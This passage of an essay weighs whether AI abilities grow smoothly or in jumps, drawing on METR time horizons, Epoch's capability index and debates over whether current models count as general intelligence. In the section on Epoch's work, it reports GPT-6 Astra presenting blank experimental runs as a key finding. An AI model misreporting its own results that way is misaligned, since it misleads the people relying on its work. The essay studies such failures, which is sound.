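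A second argument is that steady technical progress can cross a payoff threshold. A slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts answers with an example about guns. Suppose an ordinary gun costs $100 and fires at 100 metres per second, and a gun that passed 500 would be a hundred times as useful. The faster gun becomes worth building once it costs a little less than $10,000, so the first might cost $9,500. The buyer gets a hundred times the usefulness for 95 times the price, so value for money rises by only about 5%, even though speed has jumped fivefold.

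Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. They were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

The gun makers, however, know where the threshold is and can pay to reach it early. AI developers might not know a threshold exists. If so, they could cross it on an ordinary budget, and value for money would jump as well. The argument also allows a jump in the gun's speed, which someone facing the gun has more reason to care about than its price. So even if AI Impacts is right about economic value, a machine's abilities could still jump.

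The third argument is that human-level skill is the threshold. People do most of the world's work, so a machine that went from slightly worse than a person to slightly better could suddenly become far more valuable. AI Impacts objects that people vary widely in skill, and that a machine will overtake them at different times on different tasks. It would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some important ability.

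Many jobs can't be divided up so easily, though. A self-driving car needs every skill that driving requires before it can replace the driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts points out that people can often use a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers do with computer navigation. But drivers can't use a computer's fast reactions while still doing the steering. In such cases a machine's strengths could improve without much effect until its worst skill was good enough, as the speed of planes did until their range was long enough.

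### Humans as a faster rate of growth

Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that history as a whole has gone this way, with long periods of steady growth and a few rapid shifts to a faster rate. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, from Hanson's blog, gives these approximate figures, from which the speed-ups follow:

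| Period of growth | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 500 million years ago | 30 million years | – |
| Human foragers | a few million years ago | 250,000 years | 120 times |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | a few hundred years ago | 15 years | 67 times |

On this account, humans started a process that grew about a hundred times faster than the one before, rather than arriving with a sudden set of new powers. If output doubled every 250,000 years, it rose by only about 0.02% in a 70-year lifetime, far too little for anyone to notice. The consequences were vast because the growth continued for so long.

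Hanson expects human-level machines to bring a similar change. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicted that it would be more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Each earlier shift took less than one doubling time of the old economy, so the next should take a few years at most. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate that growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times and the economy would double in a week to a month. However, dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) suggested a doubling time of days but said the evidence for this was weak.

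The series contains only three speed-ups, and the first compares brain growth with economic growth. Estimates of what people produced in prehistory are also very rough. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* adds that modern growth could have come from continuous acceleration, without separate modes. Hanson himself estimated a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

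His theory is still useful because it distinguishes a faster rate of growth from a leap in what one machine can do. He expected the economy to change abruptly, but thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put that chance at over 10%.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Yudkowsky objects that people get different answers by choosing different comparisons. Hanson compares advanced AI with the rise of farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with the steady improvement of computer chips, and someone else grouped it with beliefs that a new world was coming, which have never come true. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky says that anyone who calls both the rise of farming and self-improving AI a "singularity" has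 already assumed most of the conclusion. The only event he would compare with self-improving AI is the origin of life.

Yudkowsky also argues that a trend can break when its cause changes. Human engineers, who always think at about the same speed, have doubled the speed of computers roughly every 18 months. If the engineers ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and infinitely many doublings would take only three years in total. He doesn't take this calculation literally, but he expects faster engineers to make faster progress than the old trend.

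Hanson answers that whether two things are alike depends on why one is comparing them. A hammer may resemble a mask to someone decorating a wall, but not to someone packing a tool kit. He prefers the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers have tested them on other cases, whereas Yudkowsky devised many of his concepts himself.

The argument resumed in 2021, this time about AI Impacts' data. In a discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that the history of steam engines and telescopes is almost no evidence about how powerful a machine that can do science as people do would be, because humans have already shown what general intelligence can do. He compared relying on that history to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it might not have your book because most shops don't sell books.

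But Bensinger's comparison assumes that we already know which group general intelligence belongs to. Christiano asked why *Homo erectus* and present-day AI shouldn't be in the same group as humans and AGI. If they are, the group includes much less dramatic cases. Ngo added that past inventions are informative even if bridges have nothing in common with minds, because people have to invent both. If great leaps of insight are rare, a route to AGI that doesn't need one is more likely to come first.

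Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested starting with a chance of about 5% that AI will make a sudden leap of this kind, then adjusting it as we learn more about the technology. To get from 5% to 50%, we would need evidence 19 times as likely if there is a leap as if there isn't. Starting from AI Impacts' 32%, evidence about twice as likely would be enough. So the record of other technologies puts the burden of proof on people who expect a leap, but how much evidence they need depends on which technologies we count and what we call a jump.

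There can sometimes be good reason to predict a jump that past trends don't suggest. Before physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, nothing in the history of explosives suggested a weapon thousands of times as powerful as TNT. Physicists were soon able to calculate that such a weapon might be possible. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for minds, so people still argue about historical cases such as bridges and ships.

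## Whether AI abilities have grown smoothly or in jumps

AI Impacts' investigation covered only two measures of AI. Researchers have since tested well over a hundred language models on shared sets of tasks, so they can now look for jumps in AI directly.

The first reported jumps came from comparing small language models with large ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists abilities that larger models had and small ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' scores. For example, versions of GPT-3 were very bad at three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and then improved sharply. Such jumps raised the possibility that general intelligence could also appear without warning.

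Wei and colleagues had warned that all-or-nothing marking might hide gradual improvement. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that it usually did. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, its scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by marking them more harshly.

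### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened on the others, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

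From the top row to the bottom, the partial score rises by about a quarter, while the chance of finishing rises about seventyfold.

This rise doesn't require anything new to happen inside the model, and anyone tracking the partial scores could have predicted it. To that extent the jump is an illusion. But 16 correct steps out of 20 are no use to someone who needs a working program. For that person, the model has crossed a threshold in ability, from useless to fairly dependable, without a sudden change in how it works.

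The threshold created by compounding errors is mild, because tasks of different lengths come within reach at different times and the range of tasks a model can do grows gradually. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 60% of ten-step tasks but only 0.6% of hundred-step tasks. Unlike a chain reaction, this process has no single critical value. Many abilities would jump together only if they all depended on the same thing the model lacked, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect that.

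Later research found that the steps are not really independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, so they only had to carry out a long series of simple steps. Small gains in accuracy per step let models complete much longer tasks. But models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but training them to reason before answering helped.

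Chance differences between training runs can also produce sharp results, even without the effects of scoring. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, a network tended either to learn the skill or to miss it, with little in between, and the odds of learning it changed gradually with size. A company that trains one model of each size could therefore see a real jump in ability, even though the odds had changed only gradually.

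### The length of task that AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. It pays people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. Each AI agent (a model with tools, working on its own) then attempts every task about six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The length at which the chance is 50% is the model's "time horizon". It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

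GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The best models reached about an hour in March 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that August. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026 on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

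That is roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, had already reported the faster rate. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, accounted for a sizeable share of computing spending. Growth had not slowed by November.

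Progress can speed up without jumping. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. Instead, he found that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher made predictions for 2026 in mid-January and soon judged the ones about software engineering much too conservative.

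The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error in only the longest tasks would change the growth rate, for instance if METR had given those tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

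METR has also had trouble making tasks hard enough. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its revised set had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model had jumped well past that point, METR could not have told how far.

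Critics make the more basic objection that the tasks behind the METR graph differ from real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the tasks must be ones a computer can score, that none involves working with anyone else, and that mistakes carry a penalty in few of them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter time horizons on real work, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening.

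OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports part of this criticism. It reports that between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So the agents still failed more often than not on tasks far shorter than 27 hours. But by October they did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle at a 23% success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Growth on real work may be slower than on METR's tasks, but by OpenAI's figures it was still rapid.

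Less is known about work that nobody can score automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A smooth trend on programming tasks can't rule out a later jump in judgement.

### Reasoning models and the change of slope

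Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived in September 2024. The highest score rose by about 6 points a year before then and has risen by about 14 points a year since.

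The trend line jumped slightly and changed slope when the first reasoning models came out. The old line stood at about 132.6 and the new one started at 137.3, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts, by comparison, was looking for jumps of at least ten years of progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the break was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and comparing how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, including time horizons, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Some steadily accelerating curves did almost as well, so progress may have sped up more gradually than the two lines suggest. Companies also made several changes at about the same time, such as using more reinforcement learning and more computing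 power for each answer, and the effects of these changes can't be separated using the data.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to write working code, without outside tools. Companies have not focused their training on that kind of task. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers.

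It is harder to say whether large language models arrived as a jump, because Epoch's current index leaves out models released before 2023. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, while a version of GPT-3.5 released three months later scored 113. That difference equals about two years of progress at the rate that followed. GPT-4 then led the index for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points. A jump followed by a long pause can produce a modest average rate of growth. The pattern might also mean only that one company was well ahead of the others.

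The trend shows no similar break when agents arrived. Better agents may be part of the reason time horizons now grow faster, but agents improved alongside reasoning models, and METR's measure itself tests agents.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. The trend since 2024 predicted 168, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. It was at the very top of the range in which Epoch's method expects 90% of new record-holders to fall. One such result could be luck, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days, which makes a real acceleration more likely.

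Anthropic's internal data also point to faster progress. After examining them for 11 weeks, METR concluded that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in the research, though it considered this figure very uncertain. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.

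Taken at face value, METR's estimates mean that AI was responsible for almost 40% of Anthropic's progress. In Christiano's example of machines overtaking people, AI reaches a share that size between the second and third years, just before it catches up with human researchers. The comparison is crude, because Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and their contributions can't simply be added to the AI's.

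Whether this was a jump or a change of slope depends on which models you count. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), says that the public models alone could suggest a single step at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, he thinks the data fit only a steeper slope. A company that works steadily but rarely releases models will seem to outsiders to advance in jumps.

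### From 2.5% to 41.3% of paid projects

An index of test scores doesn't show how much useful work a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the two leading models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects that people had been paid to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the company's new model.

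This looks like a leap, but steady gains in reliability could produce it. If every project took 20 steps and any mistake was fatal, each score would correspond to a certain accuracy per step:

| Agent | Projects completed to standard | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Best in October 2025 | 2.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 92.6% |
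| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 95.7% |

The error rate per step falls from 16.8% to 4.3%, halving about every six or seven months. The number of steps is a guess, but changing it hardly affects the halving time. With 100 steps, the error rate would fall from 3.6% to 0.9%, again by a factor of about four.

In this simple model, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors can handle tasks about four times as long. METR's trend implies a twelvefold increase in task length over thirteen months, which would have raised the index from 2.5% to about 74%. The index rose to 41.3%, so performance on complete paid work improved more slowly than the model and METR's trend together predict, and the rise needs no special explanation.

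METR's data also contradict the arithmetic's assumption that failures are random slips. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, but it always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks.

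Random slips therefore explain only part of the failures. Many tasks must require something that a particular model can't do, however often it tries. Progress comes partly from gaining these missing skills, and each could appear suddenly while the average across hundreds of tasks rises smoothly. If very many tasks required the same missing skill, gaining it would produce the kind of jump that the threshold view predicts.

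The latest rise on the Remote Labor Index might contain a small jump of this sort. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, scored 21.3%. At the earlier rate of improvement, that gain would have taken about seven months. It is hard to say which skill made the difference. Fable 5.2 reads charts far better than Fable 5.1, for example, scoring 73.4% against 44.8%. But GPT-6 Astra reads charts nearly as well, at 71.0%, and completed only half as many of the freelance projects as Fable 5.2.

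### What each side expected, and what a jump would look like

The evidence so far fits Christiano's prediction that useful but limited systems would come first, and that progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research. It fits much less well with the view that abilities appear without precursors, since each record-breaking model has had a slightly weaker predecessor.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect threshold effects and don't think smooth curves are evidence against such effects. On the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It, they accept that time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but think progress looks less smooth when viewed in other ways. AlphaGo's victory shocked people even though researchers could later draw a smooth curve through the methods behind it. They suggest that AI might cross a threshold when it gains long-term memory, can keep learning, or can build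 better AI.

They mention that a model three or four times larger might be enough, the same ratio as a human brain to a chimpanzee's. Language models have already grown by far more than that. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate, which is equivalent to five or six successive increases of that size. The models became much more capable, but no single increase produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Size alone is therefore a poor candidate for the missing piece, which leaves the others on their list.

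Smooth progress can also be alarmingly fast. Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board, said in November 2026 that there was a reasonable chance that within six months AI would cause a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones describes such short timescales as an outlier even among people who worry about AI. Someone can hold Christiano's view without expecting any break in the trend.

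A jump would have to stand out from the trend on Epoch's index. That trend predicts a score of 170 for the end of 2026, and nine times out of ten a new record should fall between 166 and 176. A model a year ahead of the trend would score about 184. A ten-year jump would be 140 points, nearly twice the gap between the weakest of Meta's first LLaMA models, released in February 2023, and Claude Fable 5.2. Measuring jumps in years makes them seem small when the field moves this fast. On METR's measure, a year's progress would lengthen a 27-hour time horizon to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

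Current tests might not be able to measure a jump of that size. METR would need tasks that take people months, and would have to pay people to complete them. The Remote Labor Index can't go above 100%, so it would give the same score to a model barely good enough for every project and one far better than any professional. If the improvement came from AI speeding up AI research, it would probably appear first in a company's unreleased models, which outsiders could test only with the company's permission.

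## Whether current AI systems are generally intelligent

The five-step argument ends with a machine that thinks as well as a human, and some people believe we now have one. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September 2026. Within hours the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. In Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an analyst criticises Huang for never explaining what he meant by AGI. The analyst also criticises Marcus for helping to write one definition but then judging machines by a harder list of ten requirements, several of which sound more like superintelligence.

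### One model, many fields

The best reason to think Brockman and Huang are right is the range of things a single model can do. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra can find the relevant facts in a set of legal documents and use them to write up a case. On one legal test, which gives a zero for any invented citation, it passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It also answers questions about spreadsheets and public accounts, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. It got 62.5% of such questions right on all five attempts.

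Anthropic's latest model is similarly broad. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model accurately predicted the structures of 28 of 34 protein shells that carry gene therapies into cells. It also coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents over eight days to write an operating system that starts up on a laptop. It scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version, and beat most systems that engineers had built to control robots.

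The robot score is especially relevant to generality because Anthropic says the model's skill extends to robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. Ethan Mollick gives another example in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to light the keys and read input from the knob, and wrote six games, all from one request.

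Mathematics provides the most striking example. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid does slightly better, with roughly

*n*^(1 + *C* / log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement, and most mathematicians agreed for nearly 80 years.

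In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements of *n* points have at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the guaranteed number of pairs per point doubles each time the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. In Erdős's grids, the factor needed for each doubling eventually keeps increasing.

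OpenAI staff were trying the model on a collection of Erdős's problems and had not singled this one out. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a procedure for searching through proofs. The model's proof relied on algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary integers. Few people had expected that field to be useful here.

### The argument in *Nature*

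Even before that result, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks had argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, where all four work, they first reject requirements that no person meets. Nobody knows everything or can master every task, and people have false memories much as language models make things up. The four also deny that a mind needs a body that can act, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

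Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest consists of basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university found that judges in a Turing test identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think that leading models had reached the expert tier by early 2026, and that it would be unfair to demand the superhuman tier because hardly any humans reach it.

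This is a good answer to anyone who expects AGI to be perfect. It is less convincing as evidence of general intelligence, because an exam result is a better guide to a person's other abilities than to a machine's. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also learn a new colleague's name, follow the plot of a film and notice when a plan isn't working. We know from experience that these abilities tend to occur together in people, but a machine that does as well at the olympiad may lack the others.

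*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a personal website, objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms were interchangeable. Its author objects more to the question than to their answer.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also replied in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material. They add that two minds can give the same answers for different reasons. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even photographs they haven't seen before, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason as we do. In one experiment, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts in cases where there was little evidence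 and people withheld judgment.

The pigeon example is hard to reconcile with the original meaning of AGI, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues also want to keep. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an example of that meaning. That definition measures intelligence only by the rewards an agent earns, however it earns them. By that standard, a strange method matters only if it leads to failures elsewhere.

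They also played down the first Erdős problems that AI had solved, since some of these were open only because few people had looked at them. That objection was reasonable at the time, but it doesn't apply to the unit distance problem. The mathematician Noga Alon told OpenAI that he thought every specialist in the field had worked on it. Number theorists already knew the tools that the model used, so a determined critic could still call the proof a recombination of existing techniques, though the same is true of most human proofs.

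### Unfamiliar games

If models only repeat patterns from their training, they should do badly at problems designed to be new. ARC Prize, a non-profit, builds such problems. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple games with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed.

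GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a run at a different setting, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient than machines in this way, and it called the result a step change in what leading models can do.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not think GPT-6 Astra meets that definition, because the games have fixed rules and a clear end, unlike most of life. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems fail whenever they face something new.

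### Learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it. After a month, a new employee knows which figures the boss cares about and which files are out of date. A language model usually stops changing when its training ends. It can use any information it is given, including notes from earlier tasks, but otherwise doing one task doesn't make it better at the next.

In July 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models improve at a complex board game by playing it, and concluded that they struggle to learn from experience. Newer generations of models have become better at *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, but this didn't require any single model to improve through practice. According to Epoch AI, the best models were winning more than nine out of ten runs at the game's basic difficulty by October, half a year after models had found it hard to beat.

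Current systems' skills are also uneven. The blogger thezvi finds in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Mollick defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He thinks its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

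Lists of AI systems' weaknesses go out of date quickly. Todd pointed out in *Do we already have AGI?* that leading models couldn't beat a Pokémon game made for children. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out, people were using its Pokémon play to demonstrate its abilities.

### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI tested how close AI is to doing a real job by giving models tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The researchers graded the results against the standards they apply to staff, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

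This doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to replacing the staff, because the points they earned may have been the easy ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to copy but drew a graph too cluttered to read. A human employee would have had to revise or discard each of these pieces of work.

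Hong published another round in November, again testing six models and grading their work by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of test scores. None of the six met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out what mattered in their results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

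The last of these failures may be the most serious, because a system that can't tell good work from bad can't improve by checking itself. This failure would also help explain why models have done so well in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong.

The failure on every task is limited evidence against general intelligence, for two reasons. First, Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed one about making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the easiest tasks means that models will keep failing the test for longer than they would fail at the job itself. Second, the tasks are held to the standard of a trained professional. Most educated adults would fail them on their first day, and nobody would say that those adults lacked general intelligence.

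However, those adults could learn, and many would be doing acceptable work after six months of corrections from colleagues. The test would be more informative about generality if it measured how much a model improved over six months of the same kind of correction.

### Adding up ten abilities

The score devised by Hendrycks and colleagues is a more systematic attempt to measure breadth. They took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistics on human test results. The marks for each ability, out of ten, are as follows:

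| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores date from October 2025, and some are surely too low for today's models. For instance, the score of 7 for reasoning about new problems looks out of date after GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games.

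Like the *g* factor, the list comes from studying how people differ, so it may leave out abilities that all healthy adults have to about the same degree. A machine could therefore score 100 and still lack one of these abilities.

The total also depends on how one combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions the use of a simple average, which lets a high score in one ability offset a zero in another. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, a measure that penalises uneven profiles would cut GPT-5's total from 57% to about 24%.

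A more extreme alternative is to multiply the ten marks together, as fractions of full marks, and take the tenth root. This is the geometric mean, and it treats every ability as essential. The two methods disagree most about what would happen if GPT-5 gained a long-term memory and nothing else changed:

| GPT-5's mark for storing memories | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% |
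| 1 | 58% | 49% |
| 5 | 62% | 57% |
| 10 | 67% | 61% |

With the average, each extra mark for memory adds one point to the total. With the geometric mean, the first mark adds 49 points and the other nine add 12 between them. Which method is better depends on the task. The average is closer to the truth for someone who wants a contract translated, since the translator doesn't need to remember last week. The geometric mean is closer for someone who wants a colleague to run a project for a year, because that work can't be done without such memory.

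### A general factor for machines

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor, much like the *g* factor in people, in the results of 591 language models on 12 tests. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, fitted the results better than one. Both studies covered models far weaker than today's.

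Epoch's index shows a common factor in models' abilities, since its single number predicts a model's results on many tests fairly well. Jaeho Lee showed the limits of that factor in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* by splitting the index by field. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, so it led in that field while GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics.

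A general factor across models is weaker evidence of a single underlying ability than it may seem. Among children of different ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Newer language models are likewise trained with more computing power and better data, which would raise their scores on every test even if the abilities being tested had nothing else in common.

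### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They think it is a mistake to look for one correct total score, because there are a great many goals and environments and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. A machine that ranks above a person under one reasonable formula will rank below that person under another equally reasonable one.

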